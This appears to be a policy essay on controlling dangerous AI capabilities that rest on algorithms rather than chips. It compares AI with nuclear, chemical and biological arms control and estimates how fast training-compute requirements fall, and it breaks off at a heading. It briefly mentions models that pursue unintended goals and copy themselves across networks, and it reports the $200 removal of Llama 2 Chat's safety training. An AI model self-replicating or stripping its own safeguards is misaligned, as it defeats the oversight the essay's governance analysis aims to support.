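# Governing dangerous capabilities that depend on ideas rather than hardware

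## Why ideas are harder to control than hardware

Governments have tried since the 1940s to keep the most destructive technologies from spreading, and their best-developed methods act on physical objects. Inspectors weigh uranium, and analysts count missile silos in satellite images. Most proposals for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply the same approach to computer chips, because the most capable AI models have so far needed enormous numbers of them. But someone may find a way to build an equally dangerous model with very few chips. Governments would then need to keep a technique from spreading, and they can't weigh or count a technique as they do uranium or silos.

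Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue at length for governing AI through its chips. They are concerned with severe harms from models that help design new pathogens or write sophisticated computer viruses, and from models that pursue goals nobody intended and copy themselves across networks.

### What goes into an AI model

A finished AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer processes large amounts of data, such as text from the internet, and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model on a question or task to produce an answer.

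Training an AI model takes three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data supplies the examples the model learns from. Algorithms are the model's architecture and the procedure for adjusting its weights. Compute is the calculation and the chips that perform it. Combining these takes skilled people, whose talent Sastry and colleagues count as a secondary input.

Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting the chips for a run of that size cost about $100 million at early-2024 prices. Running one copy of the finished model takes very little compute by comparison, so the noticeable expense comes during training.

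The inputs can also partly replace one another. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute, which is usually called algorithmic progress. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, was a new idea developed with about as much data and compute as researchers already had.

### What the instruments of control do

Arms control is a bargain between states to limit the weapons they hold or use. Under export controls, a group of supplier countries agrees to keep certain goods or knowledge from outsiders. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that the country that sells, not the one that buys, breaches such an agreement. Licensing is domestic. A company needs its government's permission to build a uranium enrichment plant, for example, or, under some AI proposals, to train a large model.

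Monitoring means gathering information about what the parties to a rule are doing. Verification is the broader task of establishing whether they obey it, which always involves deciding how much doubt to tolerate. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected a government's political view of how much uncertainty it could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

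A rule of this sort must also specify whom it covers. AI rules usually do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or a ban applies. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequence data.

### Counting and copying

Nuclear safeguards can check whether material has been diverted to weapons because the material is physical and can be measured. Outside a reactor, the quantity of each uranium isotope stays constant. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must therefore equal the uranium-235 in the product plus whatever remains in the waste, and a shortfall suggests that someone has taken some. Acton notes in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that measurements carry errors and inspectors can only sample, so the method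 gives statistical confidence, not certainty. Inspectors also cannot physically stop a government from building a bomb, so safeguards work by deterring it with the threat of early exposure.

Chips obey no such conservation law, but Sastry and colleagues find four other properties that help a regulator:

- **Detectability.** A leading training cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws dozens of megawatts and fills buildings the size of several football fields.
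- **Excludability.** Whoever holds the chips can keep other people off them, in the last resort by pulling the plug.
- **Quantifiability.** An official can count chips and look up their speed.
- **Concentrated supply.** In early 2024 a single company, ASML, made the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which production of the most advanced chips relied, and another, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of those chips. The specialist goods on the international nuclear export list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

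Chips are also what economists call rival goods, because while one laboratory is using a chip, nobody else can. A government that seizes a thousand chips takes that much capacity away from whoever held them.

No method of monitoring hardware is fully reliable. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of the building doesn't show what its computers are working on. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than uranium because they emit no radiation.

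An idea has almost none of the properties that make hardware easier to control. Copying a downloaded paper costs practically nothing, and removing the original from its website leaves every copy where it was. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". Any number of people can also use the same algorithm at once without interfering with one another. A rival who is denied an idea may steal it or come up with it independently. The European consortium Urenco guards its uranium centrifuge designs so closely that its machines in France and the United States are black boxes to their operators. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea nonetheless run centrifuges derived from Urenco technology that they acquired illicitly, and Acton expects a growing number of states to be capable of developing nuclear technology on their own. Seizing a country's centrifuges would not take away its knowledge of how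 they work.

Intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal penalties can restrict information, but they work poorly across borders and may bind the law-abiding while foreign or criminal users carry on. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Unpublished methods are easier to protect, and Sastry and colleagues expected AI companies to share less about their algorithms, which would slow the spread. They rate compute high on all four of their properties, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two. These ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, but their ordering is hard to dispute.

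Some capabilities can be controlled even when the knowledge behind them is open. Plenty of information about nuclear weapon design is available, but it has often not been enough to produce a bomb, because a reader still lacks the plutonium and usually the tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. AI is a harder case because a training run produces a file, the model's weights, rather than a physical material. Anyone with moderate expertise who downloads or steals the weights can skip the training and the chips it requires. With one graphics processor and $200, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released publicly.

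### Distinguishability and integration

How physical a technology is only partly determines whether states can agree to limit it. *Dual Use Deception* starts from the observation that almost all technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A treaty has to let each side see enough to catch the other cheating, but not so much that it learns where to strike or what to copy. Vaynman and Volpe call these the detection problem and the disclosure problem, and trace each to a separate feature of the technology.

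The difficulty of detecting violations depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian. Observers can judge this by the physical characteristics of military and civilian assets, how much their development overlaps, how they are deployed, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian asset into a weapon. A warship of the 1920s had large guns and heavy armor that no freighter carried, and shipyards built it by a different process, so foreign intelligence services could check compliance with a naval treaty without entering the yard. Where the military and civilian versions look alike, observers can't tell them apart from a distance. The parties must then spend more on intelligence or admit inspectors, who need closer access the more alike the two versions are.

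How much those inspectors learn depends on the technology's integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Integration tends to rise as the cost of each additional unit falls. A country that opens a nuclear plant to foreign inspectors reveals little about its tanks and aircraft. But an inspector who visits a drone factory to check a limit on armed drones might discover weaknesses that other military drones share, work out how many drones the factory could build in wartime, and learn trade secrets. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more sensitive information each visit exposes, and the fewer kinds of inspection the country will accept.

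| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Best prospects: outside observation is enough, and inspections would reveal little | Modest prospects: a treaty needs intrusive inspections, and states can tolerate them |
| **Wide use** | Modest prospects: inspections would reveal too much, but states can watch from outside or restrict access | "Dead zone": a treaty needs intrusive inspections, and states refuse them |

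Long-range rockets became easier to control once American analysts could tell missiles from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks collapsed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so analysts could distinguish them from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on their first major limits on long-range missiles. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. After such craft existed and both armies and businesses had come to rely on satellites, three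 rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

Hand-picked examples prove little, so for *Dual Use Deception* Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology they could identify that states have used as a weapon, or as a platform for one, since about 1760. They started with existing lists of military technologies, then checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations. This gave 24 technologies, which became 29 cases after they split those that changed character over time into periods. For each case they used a written codebook to grade distinguishability and integration as high or low, then compared the arms control that followed with what the framework predicts. They rate the support as strong in 23 cases, moderate in one and neutral in five.

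That score is very good, but it should be read with some caution. The people who proposed the theory also graded the cases. Thirteen of the 23 strong results come from a single cell of the grid, which covers distinguishable and widely used arms such as artillery and aircraft. The dead zone, which matters most for AI, has five cases. One of them is motor vehicles, for which perhaps nobody much wanted a treaty.

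The grades also can't explain why states accepted intrusive inspections for chemical weapons but rejected them for biological weapons. Since the 1950s, both have been graded as hard to distinguish from civilian technology, with narrow military use and wide civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was already used to domestic regulators and had relatively few secrets left by the 1990s, whereas biotechnology firms had new discoveries to protect. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the case histories, not the grades. It also suggests that wide civilian use is less of a barrier to inspections where an industry is already used to inspectors.

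A further difficulty for AI is that the dataset excludes components, means of production and support technologies such as cryptology, because none of these is itself a weapon. This rules out semiconductors and high-performance computers. A quick trial grading in the appendix puts both in the dead zone, but Vaynman and Volpe do not count such cases as support for their theory, because states had little to gain from mutual restraint over them. Applying the framework to AI is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

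The authors are pessimistic about controlling AI. They expect military AI to be indistinguishable from civilian AI, with any differences hidden in code, and they expect both armies and economies to use it everywhere. They suggest that states might do better to agree on behavior than to limit capabilities, although states could then react only after the damage was done. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), the announcement of a talk the two gave at Stanford, explicitly places large general-purpose AI models in the dead zone.

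Daley applies the same ideas to training clusters, with more mixed results. Clusters are promising because thousands of chips, with their power supply and cooling, make a visible industrial installation. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once. A monitor checking that a training run stayed under a threshold could also learn how fast a country can mobilize its compute and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

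The promising half of that answer depends on the large cluster. A regime that policed methods directly would have to read the code and notes of people doing ordinary AI research, in both companies and universities, and it is hard to think of an inspection that would disclose more.

### Five technologies compared

A 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences placed weapons technologies on a spectrum by how well efforts to stop their spread could work. In *Concluding Observations*, Harris applies the same spectrum to governance in general, with nuclear technology at the manageable end, information technology at the other and biology in between. Much depends on whether a technology has a choke point, which is a scarce, detectable input or step that no one seeking the capability can avoid. Harris counted 15 countries with plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Export controls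 on biology had to cover more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment. Most cyber weapons required no special materials or facilities.

Chemical weapons, cryptography (the design and use of secret codes) and frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) can be placed on the same spectrum.

| | Is there a scarce input? | Can outsiders see the work? | How much of the knowledge is written down? | How entangled is it with civilian use? |
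|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Yes: highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Partly: plants are often visible, their purpose usually is not | Much of the science; a working weapon also takes practical skill | Little: mainly energy and research |
| **Chemical weapons** | Partly: some ingredients have few peaceful uses, others are everywhere | Poorly: many plants can make either kind of product | Most of it: the industry is mature | Heavily |
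| **Biological weapons** | Weakly: many possible agents, and the list is growing | Hardly at all | Much of it; producing and spreading an agent effectively is still difficult | Heavily |
| **Cryptography** | No: an ordinary computer will do | No | Nearly all of it | Almost completely |
| **Frontier AI** | Yes, so far: advanced chips in very large numbers | Partly: the cluster is visible, the purpose of a run is not | Much of it, apart from company secrets; the finished model is itself a file | Heavily: one cluster can serve every purpose |

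Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology in the first two columns and is much more like biology or cryptography in the last two. Proposals for controlling it therefore rely on chips, and they may work less well if its entry in the first column changes.

Such changes are common because dependence on knowledge is a matter of degree. Computers were once so few that their number alone limited hostile uses of information technology. By the time Harris wrote, about fifteen billion devices were connected to the internet. Even the nuclear choke point depends partly on current technology. GE Hitachi, which was developing a laser process for enriching uranium called Silex, boasted that a Silex plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy. Acton asks whether a secret plant would then also be harder to find. The US nuclear regulator licensed a Silex plant in 2012 without considering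 that question. Among those with detailed knowledge of the process, only GE Hitachi had tried to assess the risk of proliferation. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

The amount of compute used to achieve impressive AI results already varies widely. AlphaFold 2, a specialized model that predicts how proteins fold, outperformed people at its task with less than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, under a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed.

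### The low-compute advance

The hardest test for any control on AI is a low-compute advance, which is a method for training a dangerous model on a cluster too small for any proposed regime to monitor, such as a handful of chips in a rented office. The advance could come from one breakthrough or many small improvements, and its discoverer might publish it or keep it secret until someone else found it too.

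Daley distinguishes gains in algorithmic efficiency from more familiar problems such as smuggling and the splitting of training runs. Smugglers may supply chips to a covert project to develop a prohibited capability, but a better inspectorate would have found them. A developer may split one large run among several firms to keep each part under the threshold, but better accounting could in principle add the parts together. Gains in algorithmic efficiency change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. If an advance lowers the compute needed, a developer can declare every chip, stay well below the threshold and still end up with the model that the threshold was meant to prevent.

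Sastry and colleagues anticipated this problem and offer a partial answer. A better algorithm helps large clusters as well as small ones, so as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will come from the few organizations with the most chips, and regulators can still reach those organizations. This is a good argument when the danger is that one country or company will get ahead of the rest. It is weaker for a capability such as designing a pathogen, because a model good enough for that task remains good enough after better models appear. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute rules could not reliably reach the hardware behind low-compute models, and they advise using the large, governable systems to build defenses against the small ones.

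## How quickly AI's need for hardware falls

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling for more than a decade. If the fall continues, a capability that requires a monitored cluster today will eventually be trainable on an unmonitored one. How soon depends mostly on the rate of decline, which published estimates put at between about 3× and 60× a year. At the slower rate, a cluster of sixteen chips could match this year's models in almost six years. At the faster rate, it could do so in eighteen months.

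### Measuring algorithmic progress

When a developer trains larger and larger models with the same methods and data, the models' capability rises in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of training compute. Better methods or data shift the line to the left, so the same capability takes less compute. If a result once took 10^24 FLOP and now takes 2 × 10^23, the efficiency gain is a factor of five. A gain of 3× a year means that the same result takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier.

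A direct test would mean training an enormous model with obsolete methods, which no company has much reason to pay for, so researchers study existing models instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes two approaches in an overview of the evidence. Some researchers pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. Others write an equation relating compute, capability and time, then fit it to a larger set of models. Both approaches require knowing each model's training compute, which companies usually keep secret. They also require a measure of capability that stays useful for years, and most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become too easy well before then.

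The most widely quoted figure, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, who fitted an equation to language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem before answering. The data stop before the first reasoning models, so the figure is best read as a historical estimate. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this error alone, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker nonetheless also estimated 3× in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025),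 with an interval of 2× to 40×.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6×. They first dealt with the yardstick problem by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. In their equation, the score of model m on benchmark b is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. They then related capability to training compute F_m:

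C_m = k log F_m + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b now stands for the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models, each built with a single recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

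That result is fragile because k sits in the denominator of an exponent, so a small error in k can change the result a lot. Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, and all three are versions of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues put the range at 1× to 50×.

The highest estimate comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures something slightly different. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute. The average slope, with more weight on the lines he trusted more, was about 60× a year, and the median was 16×. He forecast 20×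 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

| Estimate | Central figure per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2× to 40× | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | Mostly pretraining, without models trained on another model's output |
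| Epoch AI's overview, author's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | All training |
| Scher | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (forecast) | Catching up with an existing capability |

### What is wrong with 60×

Catch-up is the right thing to measure for a low-compute advance, because the worry is that a small group will repeat what a large laboratory has done. But each line is fitted to only a handful of models, and the slopes for different scores range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. Epoch AI gives an example of how such numbers arise. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to an implausible 5^12, or about 240-million-fold, saving in a year.

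Some of the early models also make poor baselines. If a company makes up for weak methods by using a lot of compute, the next competent model will look like a large gain in efficiency. Scher repeated the calculation without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, which critics had singled out for this reason. The weighted average fell to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×.

Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them toward the tests, or because the test questions leaked into the training data. Reasoning models use more compute at inference to work through each answer, which offsets part of the reduction in training compute.

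Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it learned from and took 3% of the compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A covert project can save that compute only if it has access to the larger model or a good supply of its output. Distillation also can't make the small model more capable than the larger one.

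The median of 16× is more reliable than the average of 60×, though it still includes distillation. The 3× figure probably understates how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, since it leaves out post-training. Epoch AI's survey lists post-training techniques that were each worth 5× to 30×, and puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. A simpler comparison gives a modest estimate of 2× to 5× a year. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a test of general knowledge.

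Better data may have contributed more to efficiency than better algorithms in the usual sense. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and their designs don't differ nearly enough to account for that. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic text, which other models generate for training. If better data account for much of the gain, a covert project needs the right dataset as much as the right paper, and a dataset is just as easy to copy, though larger.

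### Anthropic's disclosure

Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute goes into the leading models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capability and that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

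Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made similar points the same day, which 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the models had used far less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the work of finding better algorithms, even if training runs did not grow much. He also thought that Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors, although he could not see their figures. The company also drew conclusions about legal thresholds, which belong in the discussion of licensing.

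A 2026 Claude model under the compute threshold used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023. Few people who have used both would attribute the difference between them to the extra compute alone. Post-training clearly accounts for some of it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. After pretraining, the models were almost equally good at predicting text, but the finished models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

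The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong user worried that the news was bad for any agreement that relies on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos series, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He reasoned that if the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become about three times as efficient, repeating it would now take about 10^26. Those inputs are guesses, but they make 10^26 a reasonable estimate of what a model near the top of the 2026 range requires.

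### How long a small cluster would need

Some simple arithmetic turns these rates into dates. Let C0 be the training compute that a capability requires today, C1 the compute of a small cluster, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is C0/g^t. The small cluster catches up when that equals C1, which gives

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

Take sixteen chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a common data-center processor. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice. Over a year of about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the sixteen deliver 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.2 × 10^7, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At today's efficiency they would need 500 years to reach 10^26. With improving methods, the wait until a one-year run is enough looks like this:

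| Requirement today | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.8 years | 4.8 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |

The year of training is added to the result. Because the formula is logarithmic, a tenfold error in the starting requirement changes the answer by only 2.1 years if the requirement falls 3× a year, 1.3 years at 6× and about seven months at 60×. An inspectorate that learned to find clusters a tenth as large would make a one-time gain of the same length.

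The formula assumes that g is constant and that the savings never run out. It applies the same g to a run of 10^23 FLOP as to one of 10^26, although some methods may help only the larger run. It also assumes that the cluster's owner gets every new method and dataset as soon as it exists, whether by publication, theft or rediscovery, and it ignores the cost of running the finished model. Faster or cheaper chips would bring the dates forward. Nobody has measured C0 for any particular dangerous capability. The 10^26 in the table is roughly what a strong 2026 model requires, and a model might become dangerous well below or well above that.

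### How far the requirement could fall

The human brain is one reason to think the savings won't run out soon. A common rough estimate puts its processing at the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as one H100. Over thirty years, or a little under 10^9 seconds, that adds up to about 10^24 FLOP. This is a hundredth of 10^26, and the sixteen-chip cluster could supply it in five years. If the figures are even roughly right, expert human ability does not require a warehouse of chips, and today's training methods are far from any physical limit.

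The usual reply is that this leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the structure, instincts and way of learning that a newborn's brain starts with. On this view, thirty years of experience resemble the last stage of training, and most of the computation came earlier. An AI developer starting from nothing would have to carry out some equivalent of that selection.

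The reply is sound about the computation needed for discovery, but it does less to reassure a regulator. Evolution passes on its results in a genome of about three billion letters, which takes up less than a gigabyte. That is far too little to hold the connections of an adult brain, so the genome must mostly convey a plan for growth and a procedure for learning. People can copy a procedure, so if large laboratories do the search and the result leaks, the next user needs only enough computation for the thirty years of learning.

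Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and brains and chips differ enough that a FLOP may not achieve the same amount in each. The comparison therefore makes a low-compute advance plausible but doesn't indicate when someone will find it. One attempt to derive a date from biology, Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" forecast, originally had a median of about 2050 for human-level AI. Epoch AI notes that this may have been more than a decade too late because the forecast underestimated progress in software.

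### Methods that pay off only at large scale

The best evidence against a quick fall comes from experiments on small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions had made pretraining an estimated 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than 10×, and others taken from the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10. At small scale, they could therefore explain less than 100× of the 22,000×.

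Most of the rest seems to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, a change whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In these experiments the Transformer's advantage was about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. A second change, the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data, and it also matters more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and could reconstruct a gain of 3,360×. The two changes made up 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms.

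Epoch AI calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that gains at the scale of the sixteen-chip cluster were about 2.2× a year, which implies a wait of a little under eight years. The figure of 100× in eleven years for small projects works out to about 1.5× a year, which would make the wait fifteen years instead of three or six, but it describes projects much smaller than sixteen H100s. The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, whereas the cluster's yearly output is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the size of the 2023 runs to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated. At that scale, the cluster would already get nearly all the benefit of the Transformer.

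The study's estimates of large-scale gains are uncertain because they extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. The study also didn't test post-training, and it took its figures for better data from other papers. The gains of the past two years have come largely from post-training and better data.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers what happens if AI systems do the research while the supply of chips stays fixed. A method that needs ever larger runs would then yield less than expected. Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with the one before it, over a period in which compute has grown only a little. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods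 would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3×. Had it tried the new methods at 10^25, it might have found a gain of 2.5×.

That is a good answer to Davidson's question, which is about holding compute steady. The low-compute case is harder, because the method has to keep working when compute shrinks by a factor of 500. A technique that gives a 3× gain at 10^26 might give a much smaller one at 2 × 10^23, and no public data show whether it does. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether efficiency improves faster at large scale but did not have enough models. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison, which would be about as useful for arms control as for forecasting.

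The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent yearly progress in algorithms may come from a few old inventions that help more as runs get larger. If so, a treaty that stopped large runs from growing might also slow measured algorithmic progress.

### The compute that research uses

Finding a better method also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. If those experiments are large, a limit on chips also restricts the search for new methods. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using 36 pretraining innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to work out the total compute of the experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

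About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nine needed hardly any training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the original Transformer paper, whose experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total on a single machine with eight chips. The sixteen-chip cluster could repeat them all in under two hours.

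Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method, which leaves out failures, earlier work and later trials at full size. Those full-size trials matter a good deal because many ideas look good in a small model and fail in a large one. He also had no access to the internal methods of companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He counted all innovations equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and a cap would push them toward experiments that use less of it and methods that suit small models.

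The compute used in experiments has also grown, by about 2.5× a year among innovations that needed real training runs. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will use around a thousand H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cap on research hardware would then restrict much more research than it would have in the past, though Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The innovations that a cap would have stopped in the past are already public.

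In November 2026, people disputed the same question about a single company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research there. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the benchmark analysis, and fell to 1.4× when other companies' models were included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

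Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that METR had ruled out compute for training the final models but not compute for experiments. Researchers whose AI assistants write their code can try many more ideas, and each trial needs chips. Tadepalli used a model in which software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labor, a sensible company also doubles its research compute, and the credit splits 55 to 45. Dividing the 80% that METR credited to AI in this way gives AI 44% and research compute 36%. The split assumes that the company can keep adding chips at a constant cost. If each doubling of research compute made further chips much more expensive, AI would deserve more of the credit.

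The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, ongoing), doubts that AI assistance is the main cause of the faster improvement in AI models. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI assistants were too weak then to have helped much. Anthropic's models showed a similar single jump in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was later in applying the same training technique on a large scale.

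The public evidence doesn't establish which of these accounts is right, but they have different consequences for control. If Tadepalli is right, a hidden group with sixteen chips would discover new methods slowly however many AI assistants it had, and limits on research compute would slow the large laboratories too. The model of Whitfill and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since it treats spending on compute as contributing to progress in algorithms. If AI assistance accounts for most of the progress, such limits would slow it less. If nostalgebraist is right, the gain came from a technique that one company had and another lacked, and the technique spread from one to the other in about a year.

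### What efficiency does for the largest developers

Cheaper training benefits large developers as well as small groups. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect lets more people afford a model of a given quality. The performance effect means that anyone who could already afford to train a model gets a better one for the same money. Because of the performance effect, Sastry and colleagues expect the largest developers to stay ahead.

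At the rental prices of early 2024, when a training run the size of GPT-4's cost about $100 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $500 million. If efficiency improved 6× a year and chip prices stayed the same, training the same model would cost about $83 million after one year, $14 million after two and $2.3 million after three. After three years, a developer still spending $500 million on a run could train a model that would have taken more than 200 times as much compute at the start.

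Because large developers are ahead, everyone else gets some warning. If they test their models for dangerous capabilities and report what they find, governments can build defenses or intervene against the spread of the worst capabilities before small clusters catch up, as Pilz and colleagues recommend. The formula for t also gives the length of this warning period. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP, it is about three and a half years at 6× a year and eighteen months at 60×. In the shorter case, a company that withheld its findings for a year would use up most of the warning period.

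## Know-how that documents do not carry

The dates worked out for the sixteen-chip cluster assume that its owner can use each new method as soon as someone publishes it. In many fields, people follow the published instructions, fail, and then spend months or years finding out why.

Documents often lack tacit knowledge, the kind of skill it takes to ride a bicycle, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, diagrams or code. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that builders elsewhere still often couldn't make one work without help from one of Lawrence's students.

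### Uninventing the bomb

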